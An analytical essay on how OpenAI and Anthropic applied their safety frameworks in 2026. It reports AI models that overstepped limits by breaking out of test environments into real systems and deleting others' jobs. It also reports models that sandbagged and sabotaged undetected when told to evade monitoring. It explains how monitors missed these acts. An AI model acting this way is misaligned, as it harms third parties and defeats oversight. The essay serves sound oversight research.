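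The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards and controls would be. OpenAI had planned to update the framework in time, but Astra came before the update.

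OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

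OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and continued the rest. The framework does not specify whether controls for a single model count as a Critical standard, so it is unclear whether this partial pause satisfied the rule.

### What OpenAI paused and what it built

The slowdown had another cause as well, the recent break-in at Hugging Face by a different OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several pauses:

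- Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- It stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this training on hold.
- It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

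OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It has linked the two-week pause to the break-in, so the framework was not the only reason for it. The company said the cost and the delays to its frontier research were great. These events are modest evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. OpenAI did slow down on its own, but for weeks rather than months, and it continued smaller training runs.

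The new security controls isolate the software in which models run their code, so one break-in should not give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's weights and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that look at the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore act for up to about an hour, which is long enough to use an attack it has already developed, though not to develop a new one.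 The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation it covers.

OpenAI could hardly have chosen all of these controls correctly in 2025. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test in which models attacked software similar to what the company uses to contain them. Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through 1. OpenAI says it has further barriers behind this kind of software, but a list of approved containment software based on tests of Sol would have looked much safer than it was.

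### From "cannot rule out" to release

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered. So OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

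The most important evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal and standard tools but no ideas or hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the browser copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

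An outside security company, Irregular, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still below the threshold. It chose the more cautious conclusion despite the burdensome consequences. This contradicts the worry that such consequences will always push a company to find its model safe, though OpenAI had already built most of the protections by then.

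OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and a monitor that can stop Astra in the middle of a task.

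At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate attempts to fix vulnerabilities while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. Cybersecurity safeguards block legitimate work more often than biology safeguards do, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

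One of the protections, monitoring a model's written reasoning, also becomes less reliable as models become more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody asked it to evade monitoring.

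### Rewriting before a level or after reaching it

Anthropic revised its policy before it reached the levels it had left undefined, while OpenAI reached such a level before revising its own. OpenAI's staff therefore had the advantage of working with a real model, Astra, and could design new defences after seeing which ones it broke. They also had a strong reason to hurry, because they could not release their best model until they had finished.

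The same pressure affected the decision about when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI hadn't written a Critical standard in advance, so its leaders had to decide while an important product waited. Outsiders can read about the safeguards in detail, but they can't compare them with a target that OpenAI set before it knew what it could build. The company could have avoided much of this problem by writing even a rough standard in 2025 and explaining any later departure from it.

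Anthropic avoided making that decision in a rush. Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025, and he thought waiting until the last moment would teach other companies to drop their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. But revising early meant that Anthropic judged the old requirements unachievable without having tried to meet them for a specific model. Under a deadline, the company might have found that it could do more than it thought.

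Astra gives only limited support to that hope. OpenAI concentrated on misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model, and built protections against both within weeks. It did not claim that Astra's weights were safe from a determined attack by a major state, which is the protection Anthropic considers hardest to provide alone. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also called for international standards in September 2026, partly to solve collective-action problems.

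## Places where the required safeguards were not running

A company can build a good safeguard and still not apply it everywhere its models are used. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers until April 2026. The early frameworks also tied many safeguards to release, as if danger began only when customers got access. But in 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations' systems during safety tests.

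### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use those ratings in training. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that roughly 50,000 people had done this work on its platforms while the classifiers were off. They generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

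The cause was a traffic label, or flag, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and turned off the logging, so nothing from these conversations reached the people who review suspicious use. Anthropic could find the problem only by going back to the raw transcripts, because the logs look the same whether the classifiers never run or nobody asks for anything dangerous.

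Anthropic had planned for some people to use its models with fewer safeguards. In October 2024, it wrote that it would compensate by vetting these partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their work. Its February 2026 Risk Report listed manual vetting of exempt users among the ASL-3 protections. But outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about, such as individuals or small groups with few resources. Anthropic now thinks, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor testing its models for weaknesses.

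Under the policy in force when the gap opened, if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 protections in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. That rule depends on the company knowing that a safeguard is missing, and here it didn't know.

### Searching the old conversations

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have been useful for harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

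The result is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers. Red-teaming is the job Anthropic thought an attacker could have got, and an attacker's questions would have looked like part of the work. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. If there were only one or two, the sample would probably miss them. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous requests.

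Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that long conversations are more dangerous, but argues that a single exchange could greatly help a group with only one or a few obstacles left. That is a fair objection to relying on conversation length, but very few people want to build such weapons, and the review found no sign that any of them used these platforms, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably right.

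### The corrected rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The gap was still open at the time, and the company had not considered its feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In August, it revised the February rating to low.

The correction makes sense even though the review found no misuse. A risk rating depends on how well the protections work, and in February they covered less than Anthropic believed. The gap also lowers confidence in the protections that Anthropic has not rechecked. The Next Web reports that the company now sees an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

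The August report included two more failures of this kind. In one, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including roughly two weeks with Mythos Preview, which ran without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. In the other, described by thezvi, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions let them run without monitoring or the usual permission checks. Staff noticed only because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

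A company has to check that its classifier is running on every route to the model, because testing how well it resists jailbreaks reveals little about coverage. One way is to send through each route a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier. If a message gets through or leaves no record, staff know something is wrong without waiting for a tip or an accident.

### Tests with the safeguards off

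The contractor gap was a mistake, but in cybersecurity tests companies remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure of its models' break-in at Hugging Face that it had left its production classifiers off to measure the models' maximum ability. Anthropic also turns off its cyber classifiers for such tests. A company may therefore run a new model with unusually weak protections when it knows least about what the model can do.

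In the 2026 incidents, models that should have stayed inside a test environment reached the internet and broke into real systems while working on their assigned exercises. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Anthropic found four incidents at different organisations, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

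OpenAI's models found a way out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal. The Claude models used an internet connection left open by mistake in environments built by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Those models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. In a separate test, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, using internet access that AISI had given it deliberately. Better isolation would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments, but it can't protect a test that needs internet access.

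Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) initially attributed the incidents mostly to the setup, describing them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

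### What the frameworks required during testing

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, not Critical, so OpenAI's framework did not require the full set of safeguards during development. A test is not an external deployment, and it is unclear whether even a large test counts as the large-scale internal use that requires safeguards against misalignment, which are the most relevant protection when a model acts on its own.

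OpenAI had correctly identified the danger in the same document, warning that models able to get around its sandboxes (closed environments for running code) or its monitoring could make every other risk harder to track. But its framework required the response at the wrong stage.

Anthropic's policy had a different gap, since none of the four categories in its Risk Reports covers cyberattacks. Its definition of sabotage concerns a model misusing access it was given inside an organisation, which doesn't fit a model that breaks into an unrelated company during an exercise. thezvi finds it odd to leave out cyber risks, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The incidents did affect Anthropic's misalignment rating, but the policy set no cyber threshold that would have called for safeguards beforehand.

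### How long detection took

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Unplanned internet access from May 26; break-in from about July 11 | July 19 | A security alert about activity inside OpenAI |
| First three Anthropic incidents | The earliest in April | July 23 and 24 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
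| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |

OpenAI had a chance to act much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using the internet when they should not have had access. That information, or at least its significance, did not reach the leaders who handled a related outage in early July. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

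OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the behaviour, but it did not use them on these evaluations. It used them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. This suggests that OpenAI decided how closely to watch the test by relying on its existing estimate of its models' ability, which the test was meant to measure.

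OpenAI later ran its current monitors on its records and concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, partly using what it learned from the incident. The missed day seems less important than the weeks between the first warning signs in May and the break-in in July. During those weeks, a person had seen part of the problem and the company did not respond adequately.

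Anthropic took even longer, discovering the April incident after about three months and the January incident after about seven. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions either. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before its July search, or how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments over the past year.

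Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs, but its method missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, including the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, but like the review of the contractors' conversations, it relied on an AI model to recognise the problem.

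### Monitoring without weakening the test

Testers have good reason to turn off a safeguard that blocks a model's answers, but much less reason to turn off one that only monitors them. OpenAI could have measured how well its models attacked software while still monitoring for activity outside the exercise. Red-teamers may need blocking turned off, but their conversations could still have been logged.

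OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools, and OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers' use of that model. OpenAI reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent extra computation, which applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up 30 percent of the company's total computation, for instance, monitoring would increase the total by 6 percent.

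That is still expensive, and a company under pressure might be tempted to monitor less. OpenAI described its new measures as part of a wider tightening, but the monitoring rule closes the gap that the break-in exposed. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a run, which should help prevent another failure like the one in May.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a large security effort it began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had reassigned about 150 product engineers to that effort. Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors its internal cybersecurity tests as they happen. If a model aggressively probes the environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic briefly paused its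 internal tests to install this and other protections, and it paused some riskier training for several weeks.

Wider monitoring can still leave gaps. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, that it checked all of some kinds of internal use but only 0.2 percent of certain other traffic that showed signs of tool use. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions, a monitor that randomly checks 0.2 percent of its actions has about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of the harmful ones. Anthropic has since expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

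A monitor can also misjudge a transcript that contains the evidence it needs. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the first three incidents, those that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's own reasoning that it was in a simulation. An alert triggered by actions, such as a connection to a real website, would be harder for a model's reasoning to prevent.

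If a company lowers a model's reward during training whenever a monitor objects to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning. Anthropic says it designed its training monitor to avoid creating this incentive, but it had already exposed reasoning to the reward process by accident several times. According to thezvi, the exposure affected an estimated 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes it made that model's reasoning harder to monitor.

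### Terms for outside testers

Outside testers can find dangers that a company's own staff miss, but each one gives the model another route to the world. After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It restarted them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the model in a closed environment with no internet access by default, and check the connection before every evaluation.
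- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Make sure the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task may start looking outside it.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still makes sense if someone has left a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
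- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it goes outside the exercise.

These terms address the known causes well. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet, and then works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably stop a model that leaves the permitted area. Enforcing the terms will be harder than writing them. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither noticed. A partner's written commitment helps only if someone checks the actual environment.

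The stricter rules could also make it harder for small organisations to test models, because they may lack the staff to supervise long runs or the money for continuous monitoring. Anthropic could reduce this burden by supplying a ready-made environment, but testers would then depend more on the company they are supposed to examine.

### The research exemption in EU law

European law raises a similar question about when protections should begin. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. But it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

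The argument is partly persuasive. The exemption lets researchers experiment without meeting every requirement for a finished product, and companies run these tests partly to decide how to make a release safe. If every test had to meet those requirements, companies might test less. The Claude incidents all happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release, which is close to what the exemption describes.

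One argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models attacked real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company intended its test to leave the simulation. A regulator would have to decide whether the companies' intentions or the outcome matters more. OpenAI also distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release model" that was involved. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption would be harder to apply to its part in the break-in.

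Even if the exemption applies, the Act still requires research to comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules. But those other rules mostly deal with harm after it happens or with particular kinds of data. They don't require a developer to monitor its most capable models during tests.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment, which allows OpenAI to assess a model during testing but does not require it to. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the AI Act would not require it to either, and a company could drop the costly monitoring it introduced in 2026 without breaking that law.

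## Missed procedures and disputes over what a framework requires

A company can follow its framework only if staff know what it requires, and outsiders can hold the company to it only if they read it the same way. Neither condition has reliably held. In some cases, the company broke a rule whose meaning nobody disputed, as when Anthropic's contractors used its models without the required classifiers. In others, the company later admitted that its wording could mean two things, or critics thought the text was clear and the company insisted on a different reading.

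### Four shortfalls in Anthropic's first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and reported four shortfalls. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

| What the policy called for | What happened | Why Anthropic thought the risk was small | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Staff finished one round three days late | The extra time made the tests better | It clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
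| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff replaced the tasks without amending the policy | The new tasks measured the same ability better | It clarified the rule and planned to settle ambiguities sooner |
| Tests that bring out a model's ability | Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | It had probably not underestimated its models by much | It began tracking such gaps systematically |
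| A sixfold safety buffer | Staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish it | Capabilities were improving fairly smoothly | It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts |

The elicitation gap was probably the most serious. The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask a model to reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which they give it several attempts and keep the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, but a user who makes ten independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic described the gap in an internal report. Its public review gave no scores with and without the missing techniques, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that the difference was small.

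The policy's wording on the placeholder tasks was ambiguous because it named particular tasks but also gave the benchmark they stood for. Staff needed an amendment to replace the tasks if the tasks themselves were the rule, but not if the rule was the benchmark, since they had then found a better way to apply it. A company should not keep using a worse test just because its policy names it. But an amendment would have told outsiders about the change, and they could have asked whether the new tasks were harder or easier to pass.

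Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these shortfalls, since outsiders could hardly have discovered them. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. More flexibility reduces what the rules require of staff, rather than helping them comply as better tracking does. Under the new six-month interval, for example, the round that finished three days late would have been almost three months early.

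### Early access to Claude Mythos

Eighteen months later, critics noticed a possible breach that Anthropic had not reported. The company started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It announced the model on April 7 as part of Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix security flaws in important software. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations had access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

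A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argued that this early access had triggered a duty to publish. Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest Risk Report when "we publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than those in the report. It published the discussion on April 7, which was weeks late if the partners' early access counted as a public deployment.

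The policy did not define "publicly deploy". The post argues that it should cover any use outside Anthropic. The best evidence for this reading is that Anthropic quoted the clause in its system card for Mythos Preview to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The general public still could not use the model on April 7. If access for a limited group counted as public deployment that day, it is hard to see why the launch partners' earlier access had not.

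One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that a member of the general public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish anything in April, and the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier card or from a time when the company planned a general release. This reading is closer to ordinary English, but it leaves the policy with rules for internal use and general release and none for an important step between them, giving a powerful model to companies that run much of the internet. Another commenter was impatient with the defence and argued that Anthropic should stop writing ambiguous promises if it doesn't want people to hold it to ones it never meant to make.

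The post also discussed whether Anthropic had missed a 30-day deadline for internal models with "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. That risk is not significant if the word refers to its absolute size, but it could be if the word refers to the increase. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.6, it answered that the rule had probably applied to Mythos, a conclusion the author found too strong.

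Even if the rule applied, the 30 days ran from Anthropic's own determination, which had no deadline. The discussion was due in late March if Anthropic made the determination on the first day, but April 7 was early enough if it did so after about March 8. Nobody outside the company could therefore show that the discussion was late.

The discussion under the post contains no reply from Anthropic. The company had already changed the internal rule on April 2, in version 3.1, to compare an internal model with the models in an earlier Risk Report instead of with its public models. This fits the rule's purpose better, because readers learn about risks that Anthropic has not yet analysed for them. In May, in version 3.3, the company said it had refined how it handles updates on individual models between reports, but it did not say whether this was related to the Mythos dispute.

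The author doubts that the details affect the danger from AI much, but thinks they show whether Anthropic can write a checklist and follow it. A company that expects to make much harder safety decisions under time pressure should be able to define "public deployment" in advance.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range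 autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The dispute is over a table in OpenAI's framework that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column describes models that could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument. The safeguards exist to deal with the risk in the neighbouring column, so if that risk depends on autonomy, the safeguards should too. OpenAI's reading also fits a second table, in which the company plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category.

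However, OpenAI's framework already lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims the company can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have written the report and argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long enough to cause such harm. Its Safety Advisory Group would then have had to judge whether this was sufficient protection. The critics' reading seems more convincing because it gives both parts of the framework a purpose.

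OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also weak. The company said it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It reported that the model had worked coherently through attacks with many steps, which suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress over tens of hours of security analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that required planning and carrying out an attack in several stages.

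OpenAI could not be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability in cybersecurity, so as a precaution it assumed the model did. It could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy either, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards.

If the critics were right, OpenAI was missing not just paperwork but a protection that its framework required. It had monitored its internal coding agents for about five months, but only by reviewing their actions afterward. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

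Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, that GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through its full testing process, and that experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed its view of the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Because OpenAI published the clarification with the model, its customers and critics learned about the exception only after the company had used it.

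### The same question after Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, raised the February dispute again (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that they lacked autonomy. It could still argue that a test is not large-scale internal deployment.

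Johnston and other critics also thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston believed a plain reading supported this but saw room for dispute. One of the two routes to Critical involves unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws in this attack were serious enough. But the other route, a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, has no condition about severity. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after its review.

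OpenAI had said in February that it would clarify its intended meaning in later versions of the framework, but the April 2025 wording was still in force when the break-in happened. Although few people can have expected an unclear sentence about internal use to matter so soon, OpenAI could have published a one-line amendment once it knew about the problem, without waiting for a complete rewrite.

### The missing risk tiers

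The Midas Project's next complaint was easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company said it would assess every new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine which protections OpenAI applied.

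OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of the law and especially emphasized loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Forlini that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It had used that framework to assess all these models, and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

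This reply only partly answers the complaint. A Critical rating gives readers much of the information that a tier for cyber offence would, but the Preparedness Framework currently has no threshold for manipulation or loss of control. OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about how Astra behaves without close supervision, but readers can't tell from it which tier the company would choose, or which protections it considers necessary as a result.

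OpenAI might also argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them in system cards. That would explain the missing sections, but the public could not check whether the company had kept its promise. Whatever OpenAI promised, the law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

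This was probably an administrative failure rather than an attempt to hide something. OpenAI had two frameworks with different categories, and its staff kept organising system cards around the one they knew. A company that keeps a legal document separate from its working policy has to make sure that someone works from the legal document.

### Who decides what the text means

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer helps to amend the policy and approve deployments, and also makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. This is efficient because the officer knows what the rules were meant to do. But when a rule is unclear and a release is waiting, the person interpreting the rule is also one of the people responsible for the release. Similarly, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases, and in February it also supported the finding that allowed OpenAI to go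 ahead without the misalignment safeguards.

Employees are the next check, since they can see what outsiders can't. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report possible breaches, under a policy that also forbids retaliation, and added a way to make informal inquiries. Informal inquiries are especially useful when a rule is ambiguous. Someone who wonders whether early access for partners counts as public deployment may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking the policy but might well ask the question, and settling it before the release would have been more useful than debating it afterward.

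Any OpenAI employee can also report a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate and correct any violations it confirms. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. Without these summaries, most of them could not tell whether a decision followed the rules. But OpenAI does not promise to publish what its investigations find, so a breach that it discovers and corrects may stay unknown outside the company.

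Anthropic's policy has also provided for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right. A reviewer with access to the records could easily find a late test or a missing document. The Mythos question is harder because the reviewer would first have to decide what "publicly deploy" means. The review may also take place up to a year after the event, and the company may have changed the rule by then.

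METR's outside review of the February Risk Report objected to the quality of Anthropic's argument, not to its compliance with the policy. In version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick a sympathetic one. Neither the trust nor the reviewers have a stated role in deciding what an unclear sentence in the policy requires, though they could be well placed to do so.

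### What SB 53 changed

Before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Johnston called this a very low floor, since a company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

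The law also covers models that the public may never see. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set out in writing. O'Melveny specifies that the assessment concerns catastrophic risk from internal use. A fixed schedule avoids the problem in Anthropic's 30-day rule.

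The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a court treated each of OpenAI's three releases without risk tiers as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted every missing tier separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. Either sum is probably small compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model, and the law scales the penalty by severity, so the fine for a missing entry in a document might be far lower. The damage to a company's reputation from being found to have broken a safety law could still outweigh the fine.

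### The state's lawsuit

Neither of the Midas Project's complaints has led to a publicly announced case under SB 53. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

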